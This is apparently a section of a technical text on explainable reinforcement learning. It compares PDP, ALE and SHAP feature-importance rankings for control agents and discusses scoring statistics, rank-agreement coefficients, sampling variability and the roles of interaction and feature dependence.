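The usual score for each method ranks the warning flag first under PDP and ALE, but the speed first under SHAP. All three methods recover exactly the same effects, so the difference in ranking comes from the scores and is not a disagreement about the agent. The same reversal happens for any weight on $B$ between about 4.6 and 8.4.

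The two scores measure different things. In about 73 per cent of states, $A$ contributes more to the braking command than $B$, which is a reason to prefer the mean absolute value for describing ordinary driving. But nearly all the hard braking comes from $B$. The 5 per cent of states with the flag on account for 95 per cent of the variance of $B$'s effect, but only half of its mean absolute value.

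According to SHAP's *beeswarm plot* documentation, the default order by mean absolute value emphasizes broad average impact more than rare, large impacts. Users can sort by maximum absolute value to find the rare, large impacts. In this example the maximum is 5.7 for $B$, while $A$ seldom passes 4 in a sample of 1,000 states. But a maximum depends on a single state, so it is a poor basis for a stable ranking.

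Applying one statistic to all three methods removes the conflict. With standard deviations, $B$ leads by 1.31 to 1.00 under every method, and with mean absolute values, $A$ leads by 0.80 to 0.57. Zhu and Apley's squared SHAP values are a precedent for using standard deviations. For mean absolute values, *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) defines the ALE deviation as the mean absolute height of the centred ALE curve, weighted by the number of observations in each interval. The same calculation works for a PDP.

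Computing both statistics requires no further runs of the policy, so there is little reason to report only one. A feature that ranks much higher by standard deviation than by mean absolute value probably has large effects in a few states, and those states are worth inspecting.

For an additive function, poorly chosen background data shift all of a feature's SHAP values by the same amount, which changes their mean absolute value but not their standard deviation. Subtracting the feature's mean SHAP value before taking absolute values removes this shift. In the earlier example with a single background state, this would have brought the inflated score back to 1.60.

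### Grid points and states

Scoring a PDP or ALE curve over grid points instead of states changes a feature's absolute importance level. It can also reverse a ranking, as an earlier example showed.

*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) measures importance as the standard deviation of the PDP over the feature's unique values. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* lists this as a drawback, because a value that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs many times. This makes little difference for a continuous feature, since almost every observed value is unique. It makes a large difference for the warning flag, whose PDP has only two points, 6 units apart. Their sample standard deviation is 4.24, more than three times the flag's score over the states, and it would still be 4.24 if the flag were on in half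 of the states.

For categorical features, Greenwell and colleagues instead use a quarter of the curve's range, which gives the flag a score of 1.5. The textbook chapter traces this rule to the normal distribution, where about 95 per cent of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. A flag is far from normally distributed. If it were on in half of the states, the standard deviation of the curve's values across all states would be 3, twice what the rule gives. Declaring an on-off feature categorical rather than numeric can therefore change its score from 4.24 to 1.5.

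Coarser grids save computation but introduce errors. An evenly spaced grid is sensitive to outliers because it has to cover the whole range. If a grid would otherwise run from −3 to 3, a single state with $A = 10$ extends it to 10 and raises the score of feature $A$ from about 1.73 to about 3.75. Over 10,000 states, the same outlier raises the ordinary standard deviation by only about half a per cent.

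Greenwell and colleagues suggest deciles as a faster alternative to using every unique value. The nine deciles of a standard normal feature have a standard deviation of 0.82 rather than 1, because they leave out the tails. Interpolating the curve at every saved state, as the earlier pseudocode does, corrects most of these errors with almost no extra computation.

### Units

All three scores are in the units of the policy output. If one script records a torque in newton-metres and another records it as a fraction of a 50 newton-metre maximum, their scores will differ by a factor of 50, or 2,500 if the scores are variances. The units of the features don't affect the scores. Converting a roll angle from radians to degrees divides the slope of its effect curve by about 57 but leaves the curve's height unchanged in every state. A slope is therefore a poor importance score when the features have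 different units.

No single factor converts a score for log-odds into a score for a probability. The standard deviation of a probability's PDP cannot exceed 0.5, while log-odds have no upper limit and may keep growing during training. Mayer points out that some SHAP software returns values on a model's internal scale, such as a logarithmic one, and that these values then match the PDP only on that scale. If SHAP scores seem much larger than PDP scores, one set may have been computed from log-odds and the other from probabilities.

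### Policies that barely respond

Scores also depend on how much the policy output varies over the states. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) report an extreme case in *ReShap*. They trained agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. A neural network compressed the screen images into 16 features, and the researchers plotted each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over states from 1,000 episodes. The A2C agent took the same action throughout, and its SHAP values were negligible. The plot's caption draws attention to the axis scale, because a bar chart of tiny values can look much like a chart of large ones.

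The low importance level is useful here because it shows that none of the features had much effect on the agent's choices in those states. The order of the 16 bars means very little, since small estimation errors could easily change it. The A2C agent also took only one action in another game, RoadRunner, so researchers should check how many different actions an agent takes before ranking its features.

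An agent may always take the same action while the probability it assigns to that action varies, for example between 0.6 and 0.9. If that probability is the explained output, the features that change it can still receive substantial scores.

Scores can also be high when the output hardly varies. If $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and the two features are standard normal with correlation −0.95, their effects nearly cancel. The output has a standard deviation of only 0.32, but each feature scores 1.00 under all three methods if all three measure importance as a standard deviation. Zhu and Apley use a similar example to argue against forcing the scores to add up to the variance of the output. Under that constraint, both features would score close to zero, although changing either one alone would clearly move the output. An importance level is therefore not a share of the output's variance. Reporting the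 output's standard deviation beside the scores makes such cases visible.

### Importance shares

Dividing each score by the sum of all features' scores under the same method gives importance shares. *Hierarchical Additive Modeling of Nonlinear Association with Spatial Correlations* (2008), which relates the density of alcohol outlets to assault rates, already scales its tree-based model's importance scores to sum to 100 per cent because they are only relative measures.

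Converting scores to shares removes any factor that multiplies all of a method's scores equally, such as a change in the units of torque. It also removes the difference between a standard deviation and a mean absolute value if their ratio is the same for every feature. Greenwell and colleagues tested their score on the function $1 + 3x_1 - 5x_2$, with both features uniform between 0 and 1. The exact standard deviations are 0.87 and 1.44, and the mean absolute values are 0.75 and 1.25. Both pairs give shares of 37.5 and 62.5 per cent.

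Converting scores to shares cannot remove a factor that differs between features. In the braking example, the shares of $A$ and $B$ are 43 and 57 per cent with standard deviations but 58 and 42 per cent with mean absolute values, so the two measures still rank the features in opposite orders. Shares can differ even between two scores that always give the same order. With variances instead of standard deviations, $B$ still leads, but the shares become 37 and 63 per cent. Interactions also affect some features more than others, because SHAP scores include part of the interaction effects that PDP and ALE curves average away.

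Converting scores to shares also discards their absolute level, which is sometimes the most informative part. The A2C agent's 16 negligible scores would still add up to 100 per cent, so one feature might appear to have a large share even though the total score is close to zero.

Weak features can distort shares too. Scores are never negative, so estimation errors in them add up instead of cancelling. If the braking agent had 25 more features, each with a score of 0.02 from estimation error alone, they would add 0.5 to the total. The share of $A$ by mean absolute value would then fall from 58 to 43 per cent without any change in how the agent responds to $A$. Printing the total score and the number of features beside the shares makes both problems easier to spot.

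## Measuring whether the rankings agree

Comparing ranks avoids many of the problems of scale, because a change of units does not change the order of the features. It also matches how most people read explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Twenty-four said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. Instead, 84 per cent looked at which features came out on top, 72 per cent at the order of those features, and 64 per cent at whether one particular feature outranked another. Each of these comparisons needs a different measure of agreement.

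### Four measures of agreement

Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, compares the features two at a time. If two rankings put $C$ pairs of features in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, two methods agree on which feature matters more in a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of feature pairs.

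Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, depends on how far each feature moves. If feature $j$'s two ranks differ by $d_j$, then for $p$ features without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{p(p^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's coefficient squares each feature's difference in rank, so one feature that moves three places counts as much as nine features that move one place each. This makes it better for detecting whether any feature has moved a long way.

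Top-$k$ overlap is the number of features that appear in both methods' top-$k$ lists, divided by $k$. It shows whether someone who reads only the first few features would see the same ones under both methods.

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, $W$, measures how close several rankings come to sharing a single order. With $m$ rankings, add up each feature's ranks to get $R_j$, and let $\bar{R}$ be the average of these sums. Then

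$$W = \frac{12\sum_j (R_j - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(p^3 - p)}.$$

$W$ is 1 when all the rankings are identical, but it is not on the same scale as the other coefficients. For three rankings it equals $(1 + 2\bar{\rho})/3$, where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average of the three pairwise Spearman values. Three unrelated rankings therefore give an average $W$ of 0.33 rather than 0.

### An example with four features

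Suppose a pole-balancing agent has four features, and the three methods rank them as follows.

| Feature | PDP | ALE | SHAP | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole angle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Pole angular velocity | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Cart position | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Cart velocity | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

Four features make six pairs. PDP and ALE order only the two cart features differently, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$. PDP and SHAP order only the two pole features differently, which also gives 0.67. ALE and SHAP order both of these pairs differently, which gives $(4-2)/6 = 0.33$. The features' rank sums average 7.5, and their squared deviations from that average add up to 37, so $W = 12 \times 37 / (9 \times 60) = 0.82$.

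| Pair of methods | Kendall | Spearman | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDP and ALE | 0.67 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| PDP and SHAP | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| ALE and SHAP | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |

The methods do not all rank the same feature first, even though a $W$ of 0.82 suggests strong agreement. Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients count a swap at the top of the list the same as a swap at the bottom, so they cannot distinguish PDP's disagreement with ALE from its disagreement with SHAP. Top-1 overlap and rank-biased overlap (last column) can. Rank-biased overlap averages the top-$k$ overlap over every value of $k$, giving more weight to smaller values. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the version shown here, in which the weight falls by a factor of $1 - 1/p$ with each further place.

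Kendall's $\tau$ is worth reporting for each pair of methods, along with the overlap between their top-feature lists at the length readers will use. $W$ is a convenient summary, but it doesn't show which method disagrees with the others.

### How much a high coefficient proves

Four features have only 24 possible orders, so two random rankings are identical 1 time in 24. They have a $\tau$ of at least 0.67 in 4 of the 24 cases, or 17 per cent. Three random rankings have a $W$ of at least 0.82 about 3 per cent of the time. The result in the example is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a single pairwise $\tau$ of 0.67 could easily be.

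A given $\tau$ is stronger evidence of agreement when more features are ranked. For two random rankings, $\tau$ has a standard deviation of 0.49 with four features and 0.18 with 17, the number of features in the Walker2d robot task. A $\tau$ of 0.67 on Walker2d would therefore be very unlikely if the rankings were unrelated.

PDP, ALE and SHAP all evaluate the same policy on much the same states, and any sensible method will separate a dominant feature from one that the agent ignores. Better-than-random agreement between their rankings is therefore easy to achieve. It is more useful to compare their agreement with how closely one method agrees with itself when repeated.

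### Repeating each method

If SHAP ranks the pole angle first on Monday's sample of states and second on Tuesday's, there is little point in asking why SHAP and PDP disagreed on Monday. The following procedure measures this variation for one checkpoint:

1. Run the agent for many episodes and divide them into, say, ten batches of whole episodes. Each batch should be as large as the sample for the final analysis, because smaller batches would exaggerate the variation.
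2. Compute all three rankings on every batch. For SHAP, draw new background data and use a new random seed each time.
3. For each method, average $\tau$ over the 45 pairs of batches.
4. For each pair of methods, average $\tau$ between one method's ranking on one batch and the other method's ranking on a different batch.

Step 4 uses different batches because chance features of a single batch would affect both rankings. If a batch happens to contain many hard shoves, all three methods may give the pole angle an unusually high score, which would make them look more alike than two runs of the same method.

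Suppose PDP's rankings agree with each other across batches at an average $\tau$ of 0.85, and SHAP's at 0.75. An average of 0.80 between PDP and SHAP would then show no sign of a difference beyond sampling noise, but at 0.45 the methods probably do differ. The 45 pairs come from only ten batches, so they are not independent, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

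Same-batch comparisons are still useful for a particular pair of features. If PDP ranks the angle above the angular velocity in all ten batches and SHAP reverses them in all ten, the methods really disagree about those two. If each method's order changes from batch to batch, the features are too close to rank.

PDP and ALE have no random step once the states and grid are fixed, so rerunning them gives identical rankings. This may make them look more reliable than SHAP. A fair comparison requires new states, because these affect all three methods. Changing only the background data while holding the states fixed shows how much of SHAP's variation comes from its own sampling.

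### How much SHAP changes between runs

Hwang and colleagues made this last measurement for prediction models. They kept the trained model and the case being explained fixed, recomputed the SHAP values five times, each with a different sample of 100 background rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They used four datasets and five kinds of model. The results below are for an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, explained using Kernel SHAP with randomly drawn background rows.

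| Dataset | Features | Cases explained | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets | Pairs of runs with different leading features | Cases whose leading feature changed at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

Feature rankings can vary widely between runs. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94 per cent probability of bad credit risk, but no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The number of existing credits ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th.

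The SHAP values moved very little. Almost no pair of runs differed in Euclidean distance by more than Hwang and colleagues' benchmark for random variation. Ranks changed anyway because many scores were close together. In the Give Me Some Credit data, only 6.7 per cent of borrowers fall into serious delinquency, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that small SHAP values leave small gaps between features. SHAP values for an agent's action probabilities could show the same pattern if the agent is nearly certain of its action in most states.

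Runs agreed more often on the top three features when the background sample was larger. For Give Me Some Credit, the share of run pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49 per cent with 100 background rows to 19 per cent with 1,600. With ten features, the computation covered every subset of features rather than a sample of them, so the variation probably came mainly from the choice of background rows.

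Replacing random rows with k-means cluster centres made the runs far more consistent, but they often agreed on a different result from the one obtained with the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from that reference in 89 per cent of comparisons with cluster centres and 6 per cent with random rows. Engelhardt and colleagues, however, found that cluster centres gave smaller errors than random states in explanations of control agents. It is unclear why the findings differ. It would be sensible to check cluster centres against one large random background sample before relying on them, because runs can agree with each other and still share the same error.

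These percentages are for single predictions. A global ranking averages over many states, which removes some of the noise. But every state in a run usually shares the same background data, so errors from that source may not cancel. Hwang and colleagues also explained the same cases in every run, so their experiment leaves out the variation that comes from sampling new states.

### Testing whether one feature really outranks another

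Repeated runs show how much a ranking varies. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests of whether the observed order is correct. The tests treat each score as an estimate with roughly normal error and known variance. One checks whether the leading feature's true score is higher than that of every feature below it, then repeats the check for each following feature until a check fails. Another tests whether the top-$K$ set is right, regardless of order.

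When the runner-up is the leading feature's closest rival, the gap between their scores must exceed 1.96 times its standard error for the lead to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

To try the procedures, Goldwasser and Hooker trained neural-network classifiers on five datasets, chose 30 cases from each, and computed SHAP values 50 times per case with each of two estimators. They treated the most common ranking as the truth. At the 5 per cent level, no case had an error rate above 4 per cent, so the tests kept errors within the intended limit. But the tests often could not confirm any part of a ranking. On German Credit, the 5 per cent test could not confirm even the leading feature for more than a quarter of the cases.

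The same reasoning gives a rough sample size for a global ranking. If $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the average scores of two features, and $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the variances of their scores from state to state, the number of independent states needed is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{s_i - s_j}\right)^2 (\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2).$$

In the earlier braking example, the mean absolute effects were 0.80 for speed and 0.57 for the warning flag, with variances of 0.36 and 1.39. The formula gives about 130 states. This is a minimum, because with 130 states the observed gap would fall short of the threshold about half of the time. Halving the gap between the features would quadruple the number of states. Consecutive states from an agent are also far from independent, so the number needed in practice is higher.

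Repeating the test after every new batch and stopping at the first success raises the error rate, because each repetition is another chance to be wrong. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid this by either using a stricter test designed for repeated use or discarding the data for the two unresolved features and collecting new samples. Their tests do not apply directly to the PDP and ALE scores, which are standard deviations of estimated curves rather than averages over states. A practical alternative is a bootstrap, which resamples whole episodes with replacement, recomputes all three sets of scores, and counts how often each pair of features keeps its order.

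### Agreement between methods on prediction models

Explanation methods in general often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction), Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On news text, two methods usually gave the same position to fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP had an average rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same large regions.

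Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners what they do when explanations conflict. In 86 per cent of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training. This can produce a model on which the methods agree, but it cannot show which method was right about the original model.

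The comparison by Krishna and colleagues covers explanations of single predictions and includes neither PDP nor ALE. *On the global feature importance for interpretable and trustworthy heat demand forecasting* (Zdravković, 2025) applied PDP, ALE and SHAP to one boosted-tree model that predicts hourly heat demand. The heat supplied at the same hour on the previous day was by far the most important feature by gain, the model's built-in measure of how much each feature improves the fit during training. That feature's PDP was mostly flat and its ALE curve was flat, although the curves for individual cases varied widely. SHAP ranked current heat supply and hour of the day as the most influential features.

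PDP and ALE agreed about the previous day's heat supply, but both average over cases and can miss the same effects. Their agreement should not count as two independent pieces of evidence against a third method. The study covers a single model and compares the plots by eye, without calculating an agreement coefficient.

The largest recent comparison, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026), measures how well explanations reproduce a model's output rather than whether their feature rankings agree. It turned each explanation into a set of curves, added up the curve heights for cases the explanation had not used, and compared the total with the model's output. The tests covered 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic designs and four kinds of model. PDP did slightly better than SHAP when the features were independent, but SHAP led on real data with dependent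 features.

Neither a high score on this test nor agreement about ranks implies the other. As a control, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the heights of each curve along its grid, which destroys the link between the feature's values and its effects. Shuffling does not change the curve's standard deviation over the grid points, so a ranking based on that standard deviation would stay the same. Two methods can therefore agree perfectly on the ranking while describing different effects, which is a good reason to plot the curves as well.

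None of these comparisons includes a rank correlation between PDP, ALE and SHAP scores, so they do not provide a typical value to compare an agent's correlation with.

### What carries over to agents

The coefficients are calculated the same way for any ranking. Sampling noise can reorder features with similar scores for a policy just as it does for a credit model, because Kernel SHAP performs the same calculation on both. The significance tests also apply to SHAP rankings for a policy if the sample allows for the dependence between consecutive states.

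The percentages do not carry over from a loan dataset to a walking robot, because they depend on the gaps between features, the number of features and the background data, all of which differ between the two. The disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found among gradient methods is also weak evidence about PDP and ALE, which use no gradients in their standard form.

Hwang and colleagues found that retraining the model with a new random seed generally changed explanations more than resampling the background did on the two smaller datasets, and less on the two larger ones. They explained the same cases each time, but a retrained agent may act differently and so encounter different states, which can change its ranking even if its response to any given state has hardly changed. Scoring the original and retrained agents on the same reference states separates the effect of encountering different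 states from the effect of responding differently to them.

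## Why the rankings disagree

Two methods may rank an agent's features differently even with unlimited states and the same statistic for every score. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trace such disagreement to interaction and dependence. Interaction is a property of the policy, and it means that the effect of one feature on the policy's output depends on the value of another. Dependence is found in the states, when the value of one feature carries information about another, as a robot's speed does about the rotation rate of its wheels.

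### Interactions that average out

Consider a simplified steering agent with the policy output

$$f(x) = x_1x_2 + 0.3x_3,$$

where each feature is +1 or −1 equally often, independently of the others. The feature $x_1$ records whether the car points to the left or right of its intended heading. The feature $x_2$ records whether it is driving forwards or in reverse, which flips the correction it needs, and $x_3$ records which side a light crosswind comes from.

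Because $x_2$ averages 0, $x_1x_2$ also averages 0 whether $x_1$ is set to +1 or −1 in every state, so the PDP for $x_1$ is flat. The ALE curve is flat too, because moving $x_1$ from −1 to +1 changes the output by $2x_2$, which is +2 in half of the states and −2 in the others. But SHAP averages the effect of revealing $x_1$ before and after $x_2$. Revealing $x_1$ first leaves the expected output unchanged, and revealing it second adds $x_1x_2$, so its SHAP value is $x_1x_2/2$, which has size 0.5 in every state.

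| Feature | PDP | ALE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (heading) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ (forwards or reverse) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_3$ (crosswind) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

PDP and ALE rank the crosswind first, while SHAP ranks it last. Each effect has the same size in every state, so the choice of statistic does not contribute to this disagreement.

Flipping $x_1$ in any state changes the output by 2, compared with 0.6 for $x_3$, so SHAP is the better guide to whether the agent uses its heading. The flat curves are also correct, but they show only that changing the heading does not raise or lower the output on average.

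A proof by Herbinger and colleagues in the GRANITE paper gives the size of this gap for any policy. If SHAP and the PDP fill in absent features from the same data, then in every state

$$\phi_j(x) - \left(\mathrm{PD}_j(x_j) - E[f(X)]\right) = \sum_{S \ni j,\ |S| \ge 2} \frac{\Delta_x(S)}{|S|}.$$

Here $\Delta_x(S)$ is the part of the output that comes from the features in $S$ acting together, beyond the effects of any smaller group of them. The PDP leaves these joint effects out, and SHAP divides each one equally among the features involved. Marginal SHAP and the PDP can therefore describe different effects only if the features interact in the model, however strongly they depend on each other in the data.

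SHAP can also underrate features because it divides credit equally. Suppose the steering rule multiplied four features instead of two, each of size 1. Flipping the sign of any one would still change the output by 2, but each would score only 0.25 under SHAP. The crosswind would then rank first under all three methods, and their agreement would be misleading.

### Interactions between dependent features

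PDP and ALE agreed in the steering example because its features were independent. The slopes of the two curves average the same derivative over different states:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j'(v) = E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(v, X_{-j})\right], \qquad \mathrm{ALE}_j'(v) = E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(v, X_{-j}) \,\middle|\, X_j = v\right].$$

The averages are equal if feature $j$ has no interactions, as shown earlier for additive functions. They are also equal if feature $j$ is independent of the other features, because knowing that $X_j = v$ does not change their distribution. So, apart from estimation error, PDP and ALE can differ only when a feature both interacts with other features and is statistically dependent on them.

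PDP and ALE differ, for example, when $f(x) = x_1x_2$ and both features are standard normal with correlation 0.8. The PDP for $x_1$ is $v \times E[X_2] = 0$ at every value $v$. The slope of the ALE curve at $v$ is the average of $x_2$ among states with $x_1 = v$, which is $0.8v$. Integrating this slope and centring the curve gives $0.4(v^2 - 1)$, which is U-shaped. The square of a standard normal variable has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the ALE score is $0.4 \times 1.41 = 0.57$.

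By symmetry, $x_2$ has the same scores as $x_1$. If the output also included the term $0.3x_3$, where $x_3$ is an independent standard normal feature, PDP would rank $x_3$ first and ALE would rank it last.

The PDP is flat because it gives full weight to unlikely combinations. When $x_1 = 2$, only about 0.4 per cent of real states have a negative $x_2$, but half of the states that the PDP constructs do. ALE better describes ordinary operation. The PDP would be more relevant if something, such as a faulty sensor, broke the correlation between the features, provided the network's output for the unlikely combinations is meaningful.

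Marginal SHAP gives $(x_1x_2 - 0.8)/2$ for each feature, with a standard deviation of 0.64. This is close to the ALE score only because the features are correlated. With no correlation, the ALE score would be 0 and the SHAP score would be 0.5.

A large correlation between two features can explain a gap between PDP and ALE only if those features also interact. If $x_1$ is correlated with $x_2$ but interacts only with an independent $x_3$, as in $f(x) = x_1x_3$, the PDP and ALE curves for $x_1$ are both flat.

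Poor estimates can also make the curves differ. Gkolemis and colleagues describe a function that equals $x_1x_2$ while the two features are within 0.5 of each other and rapidly diverges from that product elsewhere. The feature $x_1$ runs from 0 to 10, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. ALE evaluates the function twice for each state, moving $x_1$ to each boundary of its interval while keeping $x_2$ fixed. With ten equal intervals, every state is at least 0.5 from one boundary, so at least one evaluation falls outside the region where the function equals $x_1x_2$. With 25 intervals, every evaluation stays inside that region.

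### Marginal and conditional SHAP

Dependence between features can also change a ranking on its own if one of the methods is conditional SHAP. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the output is $x_1$ and the agent also observes an unused feature $x_2$. Both features are standard normal, this time with correlation 0.8.

Under marginal SHAP, revealing $x_2$ never changes the expected output, so $x_2$ scores 0. Under conditional SHAP, when $x_2$ is revealed first, the expected output moves from 0 to $0.8x_2$, because $x_2$ helps predict $x_1$. When $x_2$ is revealed second, the output doesn't change. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_2$ a SHAP value of $0.4x_2$, which has a mean absolute value of 0.32, while the score of $x_1$ falls from 0.80 to 0.58. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the general formula. For correlation $\rho$ and a weight of $\beta$ on the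 used feature, the unused feature receives $\rho\beta/2$ times its value.

Conditional SHAP can even rank an unused feature above one that the agent uses. If we add $0.3x_3$ to the output, with $x_3$ independent and standard normal, marginal and conditional SHAP both give $x_3$ a score of 0.24. Marginal SHAP ranks $x_3$ above the unused $x_2$, but conditional SHAP ranks it below.

Rozenfeld argues that conditional SHAP is unsound because it mistakes correlation for causation. It lets a known feature shift the distribution of the others as if it caused them, then assumes the reverse when the features are added in a different order. Marginal SHAP corresponds to an intervention that sets the known features to chosen values and leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. Rozenfeld regards its problems, sparse data and poor extrapolation, as practical ones.

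Supporters of conditional SHAP consider those practical problems more serious. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for computing conditional Shapley values, objects to implausible inputs, as SVERL does, and warns that marginal SHAP can mislead when features are highly dependent.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values should depend on the purpose, and they test one case for each. In the first, they trained a linear model to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. But for a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the output falls when that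 feature is set to its average, so the test could hardly have favoured the conditional ranking.

The second case used real gene-expression data and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a Lasso, which is linear and tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP placed more of the 40 genes near the top of its ranking because it also gave credit to genes correlated with the ones the model had kept. This is useful for someone studying the disease rather than the model.

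Conditional SHAP can also reveal when a model uses some features as proxies for another. When Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, conditional SHAP still gave that feature credit because it was correlated with features the model did use. An agent might likewise respond to a quantity missing from its policy's inputs through other readings correlated with it.

Marginal SHAP is the better default for finding which features a trained agent uses because it assigns no importance to inputs that the policy ignores. Conditional SHAP is also harder to estimate. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, its estimates converged more slowly as the correlation between features rose. The objection that marginal SHAP evaluates the policy on implausible inputs still stands, and it is especially strong for agents.

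### States that an agent never meets

The laws of motion tie many of an agent's features together. A walking robot cannot have a foot in contact with the ground while that foot is half a metre above it. The sine and cosine of a joint angle are tied even more strictly. PDP and marginal SHAP routinely construct pairs that no angle can produce, such as (1, 1), which combines the cosine of 0 degrees with the sine of 90 degrees.

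The policy also makes features depend on each other. If a bicycle agent always steers into a lean, its roll angle and steering angle are correlated in the saved states, even though other combinations are physically possible.

Gkolemis and colleagues point out that a model can take any form outside its training data without increasing its training loss. Random exploration during training exposes an agent to a wider range of states, but never to one that pairs the sine of one angle with the cosine of another.

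One way to measure the severity of the problem is to scale the features and compute the distance from each altered state to the nearest saved state. The baseline is the distance from each saved state to the nearest saved state from a different episode. If the distances for altered states are much larger than the baseline, differences between ALE and the other two methods need further investigation.

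Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) show how much an explanation can change depending on how the method treats dependence between features. For *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, they trained an agent in simulation to move a lever to a target angle with a robot arm, then ran it on a real arm. The agent controlled the arm's three joints and its gripper. Its eight features were the three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles.

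They compared marginal SHAP with causal SHAP, which lets a known feature shift only the features it causes. The user must supply the causal order. In the example with an unused $x_2$, causal SHAP would give $x_2$ no credit if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, but the same credit as conditional SHAP if $x_2$ causes $x_1$.

For the arm, the researchers put the joint angles before the distances in the causal order, because moving the joints moves the gripper. They explained three moments from 15 test episodes, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. Causal SHAP generally gave more credit to the joint angles, and marginal SHAP gave more to the distances. Under marginal SHAP, the two distances accounted for over half of the total magnitude for three of the four actions while the arm was pulling.

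The joint angles and the distances contain much of the same information about the arm's position, so how credit is divided between them depends heavily on the method. Remman and colleagues find the joint angles' high ranking reasonable, since the agent has to control those joints. But they find it curious that causal SHAP also gave the lever's current angle the lowest overall importance at the moment of grasping, because the agent needs to know where the lever is. They suggest that causal SHAP assigned some of the lever angle's credit to features earlier in the order.

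The study covers one agent at three moments, and it relies on intuition to evaluate the explanations instead of testing what the policy uses. The software also required two doubtful assumptions: that the target angle comes first, although it causes none of the other features, and that the joint angles affect the gripper. The results show that the treatment of dependence matters for a real agent, but they cannot show which version was right.

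### Splitting the states into regions

Dividing the states into suitable regions can remove a disagreement caused by an interaction. In the steering example, the output is $x_1 + 0.3x_3$ when driving forwards and $-x_1 + 0.3x_3$ in reverse. Within each region, PDP, ALE and SHAP all score the heading at 1 and the crosswind at 0.3.

Herbinger and colleagues developed GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects) to find such regions automatically. It works with one method at a time, in these steps:

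1. Compute each feature's local effects. These are centred ICE curves for PDP, derivatives of the output for ALE, and SHAP values for SHAP.
2. Consider every candidate split, such as speed above or below 3. On each side, measure how far the local effects spread around their average curve, using squared distances.
3. Choose the split that leaves the smallest total spread across the features of interest.
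4. Repeat inside each region until further splits bring little improvement or the regions become too small.

One test of GADGET used a neural network trained on 500 simulated observations. The true effect of $x_1$ had slope 3 when $x_3$ was positive and slope −3 otherwise, so the overall PDP for $x_1$ was nearly flat. Using PDP, GADGET split the data at $x_3 = -0.003$, very close to the true boundary at 0. This split removed about 99 per cent of the spread that came from interactions.

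In a second version, $x_1$ and $x_3$ were strongly correlated. The ICE curves now included combinations of values that were absent from the network's training data, but its $R^2$ (the proportion of variance explained) on new data only fell from 0.94 to 0.92. Good performance therefore doesn't rule out this problem. With ALE, GADGET still found approximately the right split without relying on those combinations.

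SHAP values need to be recomputed inside each region, with background data from that region. Otherwise, SHAP still divides the original interaction between the features involved, and the slopes for $x_1$ are half their PDP values. This fits the view of Hwang and colleagues that the background data help define the quantity SHAP estimates.

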